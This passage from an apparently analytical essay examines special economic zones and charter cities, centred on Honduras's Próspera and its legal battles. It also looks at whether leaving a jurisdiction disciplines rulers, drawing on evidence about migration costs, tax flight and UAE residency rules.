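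This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the discipline argument. A foreign manufacturer can choose between Vietnam and Bangladesh, while a family business that makes furniture for the local market can't. Officials who don't have to treat the two alike may even give the manufacturer land that the family business needed.

### People who were already there

Many people near zones benefit. Tafese, Lay and Tran (2025) found that as zones in Vietnam expanded, workers moved from family farming into foreign-owned factories, and wages rose. A study of ten African countries by Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova, as described by VoxDev, found that households within 10 kilometers of a new zone became wealthier, with better housing and more access to electricity and sanitation. Those who had lived there before the zone gained about as much as newcomers. The share of households that owned land or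 livestock did not fall significantly, which suggests that large-scale dispossession was uncommon.

But an average over such a large area could hide what happened on the site. A circle with a 10-kilometer radius covers about 314 square kilometers, and a 200-hectare zone takes up less than 1 percent of it. If every family in the zone lost its farm and everyone else in the circle gained a little, the average would still rise.

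For *Dispossession without Development* (2018), the sociologist Michael Levien studied a special economic zone near Jaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. A private company ran the zone, which covered about 3,000 acres. The state government took farmland for it and did not legally need the owners' consent. As compensation, farmers received the right to smaller plots near the zone, which they could keep or sell. Some made a lot of money as land prices rose, but others, often poorer and from lower castes, sold early and cheaply to brokers. The zone had few jobs for people with a farmer's education, and the villagers who found work there were mostly guards, cleaners or gardeners.

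Levien's fieldwork shows how a thriving zone can leave a family living next to it worse off, which the averages can't show. It covers only one zone, so it can't establish how common these losses are. Even the farmers who made money hadn't chosen to give up their land.

Some villagers have stopped a zone by protesting. In 2007 people in Nandigram, in West Bengal, resisted a plan to put a chemical zone on their land. Police shot and killed at least fourteen of them, and the state government then dropped the plan. Threatening to move away would not have helped the villagers, because the government wanted them off the land.

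Romer's condition that the land be empty would avoid all this, but it conflicts with the economic evidence that zones tend to do well near a large city, where somebody is almost always already using the land. A government can find empty land more easily in a remote desert, but it will have trouble persuading companies to go there.

### Counting the residents

Supporters of new jurisdictions often cite a growing number of projects. In *Meta Jurisdictions*, networknations lists projects such as Gelephu Mindfulness City in Bhutan, the Catawba Digital Economic Zone in the United States and Sherbro Island City in Sierra Leone, and describes them as experiments in what a jurisdiction can be. Few of these projects have attracted many residents.

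The Catawba zone mainly registers and regulates companies that operate online, so it needs no residents. Most inhabitants of Gelephu and Sherbro Island were there before the plans. Bhutan's king announced the Gelephu project in 2023. Like Romer's proposal, it imports foreign rules, with much of its commercial law borrowed from Singapore and Abu Dhabi. But no foreign government guarantees those rules, and the land was already inhabited.

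Several other African projects have used the language of charter cities or new private cities. Itana, near Lagos in Nigeria, has so far been mainly a place to register a business. Tatu City, outside Nairobi, has houses, schools and factories, and may be the most successful of them. Its developer tends to give a single total for everyone who lives, works or studies there, which makes the number of residents hard to judge. It operates under Kenyan law as a special economic zone, so its residents keep their vote in Kenyan elections. In 2025, officials in Senegal abandoned the singer Akon's plan for a six-billion-dollar city there, when little had been built on the site.

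In the United States, Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land, and companies have since lobbied for laws that would exempt such places from some federal regulations. No freedom city appears to have any residents yet. Praxis, a company that wants to found a city for its online members, announced in 2024 that it had access to as much as $525 million. Many people call themselves citizens of Praxis, but it apparently has no city where they can live.

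Network-state settlements have some inhabitants. Srinivasan's Network School opened in 2024 with about 150 people in Forest City, a Malaysian development whose builders planned for 700,000 residents but attracted a few thousand. Malaysian law applies to everyone there. In *Functional local & network sovereignties*, Jonathan Hillis describes a settlement that his organization, Cabin, founded in a part of Texas without a municipal government. Its members built the housing and the water and electricity systems themselves. Hillis acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to persuade people to leave society and start again in a remote place, and he expects new communities to be so small at first that states will barely notice them.

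The experience of a few hundred volunteers shows that some people enjoy living this way, but not how an operator would treat a city of 100,000 where some residents are sick, in debt or unable to get a visa for anywhere else. The large populations are all in places like Shenzhen and Dubai, where an existing state made the rules and kept the power to change them.

### Attracting people and getting their authorization

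Favorable evidence on growth doesn't settle who gave a zone's administrators the right to rule. A growing population or a long queue for visas shows that people expect to do better in a place than elsewhere, but not that they have authorized the people in charge. A woman who leaves her parents' farm for a zone factory presumably prefers the wage. Her move doesn't show whether she approves of the zone's exemption from labor law, because nobody offered her the same job with labor protections.

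Defenders of exit can reasonably reply that elections in a badly governed country may reveal very little. Candidates buy votes, officials miscount them, and the winners often can't deliver what they promised. The factory worker gave up her home to move, so her choice is harder to fake than a ballot. If she is wrong about the zone, she can go back next month instead of waiting years for the next election. Closing the zone because nobody elected its administrators would also be perverse if it sent her back to a government she had no real say in choosing either.

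Migration to a zone is convincing evidence about welfare. If an official election result suggests that people are content at home while a million of them are leaving for the zone, their departure is the better guide to how they live. But the national government's lack of authority after a corrupt election doesn't give the zone's administrators a right to rule. Perhaps neither has a right to rule the migrants, even though one governs much better.

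The reply also covers only the people who moved. The farmers near Jaipur were already where they wanted to be, and the best evidence of this is that the state had to compel them to give up their land. A government that wanted their authorization could have bought land only from willing sellers and held a vote among everyone living on the site, including tenants and laborers who owned no land. Some owners would then hold out for very high prices, and some good projects would fail. Officials who think that is too great a loss can still argue that the zone will do more good than harm, but not that everyone in it chose to be there.

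## Honduras and the zone of Próspera

Próspera, a small zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the most serious attempt so far to base a private government on signed consent. Everyone who moves there signs a contract with the zone and another for its services. But politicians, judges and a government committee had to allow the zone before anyone could sign. A village had to live beside it, and Honduran voters later elected a president who promised to abolish it.

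Many details of how the zone began come from the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) of Honduras Próspera Inc., the American company behind Próspera. The memorial sets out the company's case against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between states and foreign investors. The company's lawyers wrote it to win the case, so it is more reliable on dates and contracts than on anyone's motives.

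### The law that Honduras passed twice

In 2009 soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya from office. The Congress that Hondurans elected later that year amended the constitution in 2011 to allow "special development regions", a version of Romer's charter cities. Legislators approved the change by a large majority and held no referendum.

Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to *Honduras* (2026), a history by Tercera Información, an outlet hostile to the zones. A group of lawyers accused the president, the head of Congress and 126 legislators of treason. Romer withdrew in 2012, after the government made a deal with investors without telling the oversight commission he had expected to serve on.

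In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law by 13 votes to 2, because it violated national sovereignty and the form of government established by the constitution. The Honduran constitution forbids Congress to amend its articles on these matters. On the court's reading, the legislators had ceded powers they had no authority to cede, however many of them voted for it.

Two months later, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. All four had opposed the charter city law, and Tercera Información calls their dismissal a coup that cleared the way for the zones. But the immediate dispute was over another ruling, against a law to purge the police, so it is hard to say how much the zones influenced the dismissal. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Honduras had violated the judges' rights.

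In January 2013, with new judges in place, Congress amended the constitution again, this time creating "employment and economic development zones" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish), which could have their own rules, courts and taxes. The Supreme Court upheld them in 2014.

An elected legislature approved the zones twice, but voters never voted on them directly. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress through both votes, won the presidency in late 2013, but with 37 percent of the vote and in an election about many other issues.

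The constitution required a local referendum before a zone could open in a populated area. Thinly populated areas needed no referendum, and the ZEDE law declared those along the Caribbean coast open to zones in advance. A company could therefore avoid a local vote by choosing a thinly populated site.

### How Próspera got its government

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American and former investment banker, runs Honduras Próspera. The company says that Honduran officials approached him in 2016 and spent months persuading him to invest. On December 15, 2017, the company bought 4.7 acres on Roatán's north shore, beside the village of Crawfish Rock. On December 29 it applied to turn its land into a ZEDE, and a government committee approved the application the same day.

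The committee, known as CAMP, supervised all the ZEDEs, and the executive had appointed its members. It met that day at the presidential residence. Hernández had just claimed a second term in an election so irregular that the Organization of American States had called for a new one. The company and CAMP had been meeting all autumn, so the approval was less hasty than it sounds, but those meetings were between investors who wanted a zone and officials whose job was to create zones.

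CAMP then told the company to propose candidates for Technical Secretary, the zone's chief executive. The company proposed Tristan Monterroso, a pastor from Roatán who owned 3 percent of its shares and agreed to put them in a blind trust. CAMP appointed him on August 21, 2018. Two days later he signed the zone's charter, and CAMP approved it the same day.

The mayor of La Ceiba, a mainland port where Próspera later added land, wrote in support of the project in August 2018, and the mayor of Roatán did so in March 2019. Because mayors answer to voters, their letters are some evidence of local consent, but the zone had legally existed for more than a year when Roatán's mayor wrote.

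Nobody appears to have lived on the original 4.7 acres, so Próspera met Romer's condition that the land be empty.

### What a resident signs

Suppose the engineer from Chennai moves to Próspera instead of Abu Dhabi. She signs an "Agreement of Coexistence" with the zone, and the charter requires her informed consent to it. The agreement includes a bill of rights that covers property, speech, religion, privacy and fair procedure. She also signs a contract with the "General Service Provider", through which the company delivers municipal services for profit. The provider's contract with the zone can last up to 50 years.

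Her taxes would be low. The charter caps the zone's total tax revenue at 7.5 percent of its economic output and the income tax rate at 10 percent. Only half of her income is taxable, so on a salary of $40,000 she would pay $2,000. A business pays tax on a tenth of its gross income, so its tax comes to about 1 percent of that income. These limits make her taxes less predictable than the fixed yearly fee in Gebel's proposal, but more predictable than taxes in most countries.

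A council of nine members approves the zone's rules. People who have studied the charter usually say that residents elect five members, the company appoints four, and a rule change needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes. The elected members therefore need the support of at least one company appointee to change a rule, while the appointees need at least two elected members. The engineer would have some voice, which she wouldn't have in Abu Dhabi, but residents could never outvote the company, no matter how many lived there.

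Land gives the company further influence. Landowners reportedly get extra votes for some of the elected seats, in proportion to the area they own, and the company and its affiliates own much of the land. Since 2019, the charter has also required the company's consent before anyone else's property can join the zone, so the company can stop a critic with a large estate next door from gaining votes by bringing it into Próspera.

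Residents couldn't dismiss the Technical Secretary either. Only CAMP could, and it had to choose the successor from the company's candidates. Congress removed the basis for CAMP's powers when it repealed the ZEDE law in 2022, so it is unclear who could dismiss him now.

Businesses have more freedom than residents. A clinic or a builder can follow the regulations of one of several dozen countries, propose its own rules to the zone, or rely on common law and carry liability insurance. One company has used this freedom to sell a gene therapy that American regulators haven't approved. Choosing regulations this way resembles Tiebout's choice among towns, except that nobody has to move. But the clinic makes the choice, and a patient who flies in for a week may not know which country's rules protect her, if any do.

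Contract disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center instead of a court. The center is an affiliate of the company and has joined it in suing Honduras. If the engineer thinks the service provider has overcharged her, her complaint would by default go to a center in the provider's own corporate group. The arbitrators, some of them retired American judges, may well be fair, but a resident would have better protection if the company had no stake in the center. Honduran criminal law still applies in the zone.

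Próspera's administration is digital, but there is no good evidence that AI decides residents' cases. Próspera offers a program similar to Estonia's e-residency, and the company's advisers included Ott Vatter, who used to run the Estonian program. Many people who have signed up live elsewhere and use the zone mainly to register a business.

Residents who came from abroad with savings and other options have consented about as clearly as anyone consents to a government. They read and signed a contract, and they could have stayed at home. They agreed to a government in which the company has a veto, which an adult can reasonably accept in exchange for low taxes.

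### The village that signed nothing

Crawfish Rock, a village of English-speaking Black islanders, is much older than the zone. Honduras Próspera Inc. says it consulted the villagers and that 40 percent of them now depend on Próspera. Próspera has supplied running water, English classes and transport for older students, who would otherwise walk an hour and a half to the nearest school. These benefits are probably real, but the 40 percent figure comes from a company that is suing for damages.

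Village leaders told reporters in 2020 and 2021 that they had thought the project was an ordinary tourist development and had learned only later that it would have its own government. Their account and the company's may both be partly true, because residents could have attended meetings about jobs and water without hearing much about courts and taxes.

Brimen says the company sought the villagers' support even though "these initiatives were not required under the ZEDE regime". He means this as evidence of good will, but it also shows that the company could lawfully have founded a government next to the village without speaking to any of the villagers.

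The villagers' greatest fear was losing their land. The ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate property for the zones. The company promised never to accept expropriated land, but the villagers apparently have no contract that would let them enforce the promise.

A council that the neighboring villagers don't elect approves Próspera's rules on noise, sewage and building. People who live next to a large resort can vote for a mayor who will restrict these things, because the resort has the same municipal government as they do. This difference weakens one possible defense of Próspera, which is that it doesn't need the villagers' consent because, like a resort, it doesn't tax or govern its neighbors.

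The people of Crawfish Rock have not consented to the zone. They signed nothing, and their staying can't count as agreement, because they lived there before the zone existed. The workers who praise Próspera in the company's memorial are good evidence that its jobs are welcome, but a village that gets its water and much of its income from one company also has a lot to lose by objecting. Honduras could have held a vote in the village, as the constitution required for more densely populated places, and a vote among only a few hundred people would have been quick.

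### Repeal and the price of it

Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, promised in the 2021 presidential campaign to abolish the zones, and she won with about half the vote. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law, and even the party that had created it voted for repeal. Legislators also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that required a second vote in a later session, which they never held.

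The company argues that opposition to the zones never had popular support, citing a poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters called it a main reason for their choice. But people can oppose the zones without basing their vote on them. Dozens of municipalities came out against the zones in 2021, and no legislator voted to keep the law, which would be surprising if the public had liked it.

Under the ZEDE law, residents and investors would keep their rights for a transition period of at least ten years after a repeal, or longer if an agreement with the state provided for it. Each zone's Technical Secretary could sign such agreements, according to a legal alert from Deloitte, an accounting firm that also advised the company. The company's agreement dates from March 2021. The law therefore let an official whom the company had proposed commit Honduras to an agreement with that company.

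Honduras had promised investors from Kuwait 50 years of legal stability in the ZEDEs under another treaty. The ZEDE law and CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, both entitle American investors to treatment as good as that of other foreigners, so the company says its own rights also last for 50 years.

The company took Honduras to ICSID in December 2022 and claimed about $10.8 billion, roughly two thirds of the government's annual budget. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave that figure in April, but the company had already reduced its claim. In its memorial, it asks the tribunal either to restore its rights or to award it $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for harassment and damage to its reputation. The company said it would prefer both sides "to put aside their differences",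 according to Simson's *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (2026).

The company's experts estimate that its businesses would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and are now worth about $64 million, and the company claims the difference. The experts estimate that the full business plan would have been worth $10.6 billion if the company had been able to carry it out. Even the lower claim is about ten times the $166 million the company says it raised.

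Honduras replied in its *Objeciones preliminares de la República de Honduras* (2024) that the investors should have gone to Honduran courts first. The tribunal let the case continue. In March 2026 it ruled on whether to split the proceedings into stages. In May, ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026) invited outsiders to apply by July 22 for permission to submit arguments. The claim still appears to be pending.

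The investors and the Honduran state are the two parties to the case, although the villagers of Crawfish Rock live closest to Próspera. Any of the villagers could have applied to take part as an outsider, but outsiders can only offer arguments, which the tribunal doesn't have to accept.

### A ruling that the zones were never valid

On September 20, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled eight to seven that the ZEDEs were unconstitutional. It applied the ruling retroactively, so legally the zones had never been valid. The company calls this unprecedented and says that Castro's government had stacked the court.

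Congress had chosen those judges in 2023, when the three largest parties divided the seats, so "stacked" is at best an exaggeration. The court that upheld the zones in 2014 has a similar problem, since it included judges Congress had installed after dismissing their predecessors. Each side can say that the ruling against it came from a court its opponents had shaped, so both rulings are weak evidence of whether Congress had the power to create the zones.

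The ruling leaves a resident holding a contract with a body that, according to the country's highest court, never validly existed. If she owns an apartment, its title may be in the zone's own property register. In 2019 Honduras adopted a procedure for moving titles there from the national register, but none for moving them back. An apartment with a doubtful title is hard to sell, so the ruling may have made it more expensive for owners to leave.

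Próspera warns users of its website that the repeal and the ruling raise the risk of expropriation, violence and legal trouble for homes, contracts and businesses. People who sign today know more than those who signed in 2021, but they can be less sure what they will get in return.

The zone is still open. In July 2026 the company announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

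### The agreement of July 2026

Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but this did not end the case, which the company had already filed. Nasry Asfura, whose party created the zones, narrowly won the next presidential election and took office in January 2026. He signed the ICSID convention again in March, and Honduras ratified it on July 17, with effect from August 16, as ICSID (2026) announced. The government argued for rejoining on the grounds of investment in general. The central bank's president said that membership "serves to have clear rules", according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

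On the day of the ratification, the government also signed an agreement with Próspera. The most detailed account comes from an opponent, Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso. According to Pineda, the economic development minister, Eddy Ordóñez, and Próspera's Technical Secretary, Jorge Colindres, signed a document recognizing the zone as a go-between with international investors. He concludes that Próspera will represent the country in economic matters. That conclusion goes further than the terms he describes, which would fit an ordinary promise to cooperate on attracting investment.

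The agreement probably changes little in law, because a minister can't revive a system that the Supreme Court has annulled. Two months after the agreement, Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, still described the special zones as "legally void". Pineda doesn't mention a settlement of the ICSID claim. Despite the agreement, in September the Procuraduría General, which represents the Honduran state in legal cases, filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera. The zone responded by proposing talks that would include that office (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

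The agreement could still matter in practice. Officials who treat the zone as a partner are unlikely to close it, and the minister's signature may reassure investors. The company could also cite the agreement as evidence that Honduras regards the zone as real. Publishing the full text would show whether the government promised anything about the claim, the zone's legal status or its land.

Pineda also complains that Próspera plans to promote energy, tourism, real estate and data centers, including on indigenous land at Satuyé in La Ceiba, without first consulting the Garífuna people who live in the area. Honduras has ratified an international convention that requires governments to consult indigenous and tribal peoples about measures that affect them. If Pineda is right, the problem at Crawfish Rock may recur on the mainland.

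### What later voters can still decide

Hondurans have elected presidents who supported the zones and one who opposed them. Each time, voters were also choosing policies on crime, jobs and corruption, so none of these results clearly shows what they thought of Próspera. The case that the public consented rests on its representatives' approval of the zones in 2013. But representatives unanimously repealed the law in 2022, and if the first vote gave Próspera its authority, it is hard to see why the second didn't take it away.

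The company answers that Honduras had promised not to do this without a long transition. Governments routinely bind their successors. A new president can't refuse to repay bonds issued under the last one, and if she could, nobody would lend to the country at a reasonable rate. Elected legislators also approved CAFTA-DR. Investors planning a port or a hospital had good reason to want a promise that would survive the next election.

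A bond, however, only obliges the state to pay money. The promise to Próspera concerns who makes the rules, collects the taxes and settles disputes in part of the country, which are the things people most expect an election to decide. It also benefits some people more than others, because an American company can bring a claim under the trade agreement against the Honduran government, while a Honduran who put her savings into a shop in the zone can't.

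The treaty leaves the decision partly with voters. Under CAFTA-DR, a state that a tribunal orders to return property may pay damages instead, so Honduras can abolish the zone if it is willing to pay. Damages of $1.63 billion would come to about $150 per Honduran, more than many families there earn in a month. A claim can also influence a government long before a tribunal rules. In an interview in Radio América's *Gobierno y ZEDE Próspera acuerdan diálogo este mediodía*, a minister in Castro's government said the government was ready to talk to Próspera without conditions to avoid a $10.7 billion claim.

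Voters can reasonably be expected to compensate investors for what they spent in reliance on a law. Making voters also pay the profits that a private government might have made over the following decades is much less reasonable, because repealing the law then becomes more expensive the more profit the company projected. If the tribunal accepts the 50-year period the company claims, Hondurans might not be able to end the arrangement without paying compensation until 2071.

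## Who can leave and who is let in

Hondurans who dislike Próspera, or the governments that allowed it, can also try to leave the country. In 2025, 35 percent of adults there said they would like to move abroad permanently, according to Ray and Pugliese's Gallup report, *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*. Most of them will probably stay. A person who leaves needs money to travel and start again, may have to abandon people who depend on her, and must find a country that will let her in.

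### How many people want to move and how many do

Ray and Pugliese estimate that 15 percent of adults worldwide, about 900 million people, would like to live permanently in another country. UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) puts the number who already live abroad at 304 million, or 3.7 percent of the world's population, up from 2.9 percent in 1990. About one in six of these migrants had to flee, so the number who moved because they preferred another government is smaller still.

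The gap between the two numbers doesn't show how many people are trapped. Gallup asks what people would "ideally" do if they had the opportunity, so people can say they would move without intending to. In Gallup's surveys between 2010 and 2015, only 1.3 percent of adults planned to move within a year, and about 0.4 percent had begun to prepare, for example by applying for a visa. But some people surely make no plans because they know no country would admit them.

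Americans move much less than they used to, even though nobody needs a visa to move within the United States. The share who had changed homes in the past year fell from 20.2 percent in 1948 to 8.4 percent in 2021, according to the Census Bureau's *Pandemic Did Not Disrupt Decline in Rate of People Moving* (2022). Axios' *Fewer people are moving — and it may be reshaping America* (2025) gives a higher estimate from census data, about 11 percent for 2024, but that is also down from around 14 percent a decade earlier. The decline may have paused since then. CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019* reports that 12.3 million households moved in the year covered by the 2025 census survey, 12 percent more than the year before, but early estimates in Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026) show no substantial change.

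Most moves Americans make aren't exit, because they aren't a response to how a place is governed. In 2024, 5.9 percent of Americans moved within the same county and only 2.1 percent moved to another state, according to CRE Daily's *Household Mobility Decline Reaches Record Low In 2024*. Nearly half of the people who moved in 2021 gave housing-related reasons.

A low rate of moving can mean that people are unable to leave, or that governments fear departures and treat everyone well enough that few want to go. How hard it would be to leave is therefore more informative than how many people do.

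### What leaving costs

In 2011, the economists John Kennan and James Walker estimated that it would take about $312,000, on average, to persuade a young American man with a high school education to move to a random state at a random time. The men who actually moved had far lower moving costs, often below zero, because they chose a time and place that suited them. So a minority of residents in any city may be ready to leave over a small grievance, while the typical resident would tolerate much worse before leaving.

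For very poor people, even a bus ticket can be too expensive. Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered households in rural Bangladesh $8.50 if somebody would leave to look for work during the hungry season. The offer led 22 percent of households to send someone. The family members who stayed home consumed more, and many of the migrants went again in later years without the payment. This is encouraging evidence for grants to people who want to leave, but when a charity offered similar help on a much larger scale in 2017, migration didn't increase, and the charity closed the program two years later. Governments can also use such grants to get rid of people. Since January 2026, Sweden has offered up to 350,000 kronor to refugees and some other migrants who move back permanently.

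Owning a home can make it harder to leave. Fabina (2025) reports in *Monthly Mortgage Payments for Homeowners Who Moved in 2024 Were $2,225* that American owners who last moved in 2021 paid $495 a month less on their mortgages than those who moved in 2024, although their homes were worth 5.3 percent more. Most of the difference is probably interest, since rates rose sharply in between. An owner who gave up a low-rate loan to move could pay almost $6,000 a year more for a similar house, so her town could overcharge her by nearly that much before she left, even if moving cost her nothing else. Many British lenders let borrowers transfer their loan to their next house, but these lenders may charge everyone a little more, and the option doesn't help someone who moves abroad.

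Moving is harder for people whose jobs require a local license. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner found that Americans whose occupation requires a state-specific exam were 7 percent less likely to move between states than people in other occupations. States can agree to accept each other's licenses, but a structural engineer who has only worked in places without earthquakes may need to learn more before designing a hospital in an earthquake zone.

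Pensions can have a larger effect on whether people leave. Suppose a country pays a pension only to people who have contributed for fifteen years. Someone who has contributed for twelve has a strong reason to stay another three, however badly the government treats her. European Union rules deal with this by adding up the years a person worked in different member states, and each state then pays its share. The economist Robert Holzmann estimated that less than a quarter of the world's migrants have comparable protection. Where today's workers pay for today's pensions, this protection costs those who stay, because they must also cover the pensions that people would otherwise have lost by leaving.

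Money does less to help people leave if they look after a relative. In 2015 Quoctrung Bui and Claire Cain Miller reported in the New York Times that the typical American adult lived only 18 miles from their mother. A daughter who cooks for her father every evening can't do that from another country. A government could pay a carer to replace her, but her father may not want a stranger in the house.

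Disabled people often depend on services they can't take across a border, sometimes even one inside their own country. Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for help at home, but each state runs its own program. In 2024 KFF, a health research organization, counted more than 700,000 people on the states' waiting lists. Someone who moves from Ohio to Texas could lose her carer and have to start at the end of a waiting list. The European Union has partly solved this problem for pensioners. If they retire to another member state, they get medical care there and the country that pays their pension covers the cost. This gives the new country less reason to keep them out. But the old country has to keep paying for people who have left, and a ruler competing for residents would be unlikely to agree to this voluntarily.

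Language is easier to measure. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 2,200 hours of classes for Arabic, roughly three times as many as for Spanish. AI translation can spare people who mainly deal with documents some of that effort, but a nurse still has to understand a whispering patient.

People who leave also lose their records. The engineer's next city won't have a record that she always paid her rent on time, or that penicillin nearly killed her. European law lets people move their data from one company to another, but this right doesn't cover data that authorities process in exercising their official powers, which includes most government records. Governments could give residents a copy of all their records, but the engineer might then regret that her next government can read about a dispute with her last one.

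Leaving is also riskier for people who can't come back. According to Douglas Massey, Jorge Durand and Karen Pren, when the United States tightened its border with Mexico, Mexicans without papers kept coming but fewer went home, because crossing again had become so dangerous and expensive. A city could encourage people to try other places by guaranteeing to readmit anyone who returns within three years. The city's managers would object that healthy people could then work elsewhere and return when they needed a hospital. They could reasonably charge a yearly fee for keeping the right to return.

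### Danish tax cuts and American millionaires

Defenders of exit often assume that rich people are the readiest to leave. Two well-known sets of results seem to conflict on this.

In 1992 Denmark introduced a special tax rate for highly paid foreigners. They paid about 30 percent for up to three years, while residents on the same salary paid around 55 percent. To qualify, a foreigner had to earn more than roughly 99 percent of Danish workers. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2013) compared foreigners just above the salary threshold with those just below it, who paid the normal rate. Within about five years, the number above the threshold had doubled relative to the number below. The estimated elasticity was between 1.5 and 2, meaning that when foreigners kept 1 percent more of their pay after tax, their number rose by 1.5 to 2 percent.

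Few American millionaires seem to move to another state for lower taxes. The sociologist Cristobal Young and three colleagues studied the tax returns of everyone in the United States who earned at least $1 million in a year between 1999 and 2011. In a typical year, 2.4 percent of the millionaires moved to another state, compared with 2.9 percent of all taxpayers and 4.5 percent of people who earned about $10,000 (Young 2018, *The Myth of Millionaire Tax Flight*). Of the millionaires who moved, 47 percent went to a state where their income tax would be lower, and 32 percent went to one where it would be higher. Young attributes the difference, 15 percent of moves, to taxes, which amounts to only about 0.3 percent of millionaires a year. Even this may be too high, because the effect disappears when Florida is excluded, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires*,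 and people have other reasons to like Florida.

The two studies looked at people in different situations. Most American millionaires had become rich where they lived. *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes* (Young, 2026) lists marriages, children, businesses and local contacts as the ties that keep successful people in a place. Recent graduates have few of these ties and move the most. The foreigners who came to Denmark were choosing where to work next and did not yet have such ties there.

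Kleven and colleagues found the same contrast within Denmark. Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also get the special rate if they returned, but they responded to it much less than foreigners did.

The tax differences also varied in size. A foreigner in Denmark kept about 70 of every 100 kroner instead of 45, while the top tax rates of neighboring American states differ by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Denmark is also small and started with few highly paid foreigners, so a modest number of arrivals could double their number. Suppose a country has 10,000 settled top earners and 400 foreign ones. A tax cut that doubles the foreign group adds 400 people. If 0.3 percent of the settled group leave in a year because of taxes, the country loses 30.

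*Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020), a later review, likewise concludes that responses vary greatly with the group, the size of the jurisdiction and other policies. *Taxing the Rich* (Young and Lurie) studied top earners after the 2017 federal tax reform and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many could work from anywhere. It found that taxes mattered at the margin, but local ties mattered more. An earlier version of the paper describes a small "anomic elite" who have few ties and are highly mobile.

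Governments compete mainly for people who haven't settled yet. A resident who has married, bought a house and built up a list of clients has lost much of the bargaining power she had on arrival. Denmark taxed newcomers at little more than half the rate for established residents with the same income. The newcomers' pay before tax was 5 to 10 percent lower, which suggests that employers took part of the benefit.

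### Choosing who may come in

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but apart from asylum it includes no right to enter another country. The philosopher Phillip Cole thinks this is inconsistent, because a person can't leave one country without entering another. Christopher Heath Wellman, who defends a country's right to exclude people, compares migration to marriage, where a person's right to leave doesn't oblige anyone else to marry them.

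Wellman's comparison may show that a country does no wrong when it refuses the engineer. But it doesn't help defenders of exit, because a woman whom every other country has refused has to stay where she is, whether or not those countries wronged her.

For most people, barriers to entry are larger than any of the costs above. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared the wages of immigrants in the United States with those of similar workers in 42 countries of origin. They estimated that these barriers were equivalent to charging a man with little education more than $13,700 a year, which is more than many of these men could earn at home.

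Governments admit people selectively. Canada gives applicants points for youth, education and proficiency in English or French. Australia can refuse somebody whose health care would cost the public too much, and in 2024 it set the limit at A$86,000, usually counted over five years. Towns that can't legally exclude newcomers can still do so through housing prices. If a town allows only large houses on large plots, poor families usually can't afford to move there for its schools. The journalist Yoni Appelbaum, quoted by Axios, blames "discriminatory zoning laws" and "community gatekeeping" for much of the decline in how often Americans move.

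Selecting residents also makes it harder to judge a government by its results. A city that admits only healthy engineers under forty will have little crime, low medical costs and satisfied residents even if its officials are mediocre, so it may look better than a well-run city that admits anyone.

### Residence in the UAE

The UAE relies on this kind of selection more than almost any other country. UN DESA estimates that 8.2 million of its residents, or 74 percent, are international migrants, and other estimates put the share closer to 90 percent. Foreigners can't vote. Citizens elect half of an advisory council, and the rulers decide which citizens may take part.

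Under the *kafala* system, a foreigner normally needs a sponsor, such as an employer or a husband, or enough money to qualify without one. Since the 2011 reform, employers have had less power to block a change of job, and a labor law that took effect in 2022 forbids them to keep workers' passports. But the employer still applies for the worker's permit and cancels it when the job ends. A separate law covers domestic workers.

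If the engineer from Chennai loses her job, she has a grace period, usually between 60 and 180 days depending on her permit, to leave or find another basis for staying. Since 2023 a compulsory insurance scheme has paid people who lose their jobs 60 percent of their basic salary for up to three months. She can't renew her permit if she no longer qualifies for it, however quickly TAMM handles renewals.

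This makes the refusal of her consultancy license more serious than it first seemed. Self-employed professionals with enough income can get a five-year "green" permit without an employer, so the license could have been her first step towards living in Abu Dhabi independently. Without it, her right to stay depends on an employer as well as the government.

Wealthier people get more secure residence. A ten-year "golden" permit is open to those who invest AED 2 million (about $545,000) in property and to skilled professionals who earn at least AED 30,000 a month, among others. Holders need no sponsor, and they can stay abroad for more than six months, after which an ordinary permit usually lapses. Other countries also want these people most, so the government offers the most secure residence to those who can already most credibly threaten to leave.

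The United Arab Emirates can deport a foreigner who has no criminal conviction if the authorities think public security, morals or the public interest requires it. Citizenship would protect foreigners, but they can't apply for it. Since 2021, rulers and senior officials have been able to nominate investors, scientists and other selected foreigners for citizenship. Some residents can't leave because a creditor can ask a court to ban them from traveling over a debt of AED 10,000 (less than $3,000).

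In the discipline argument, rulers behave well because residents might leave. Here the ruler can also expel residents, and expulsion hurts the resident more than the ruler. The ruler loses one engineer out of thousands, while the engineer loses her job and her home. A resident who knows this may hesitate to complain even about something as minor as a parking fine.

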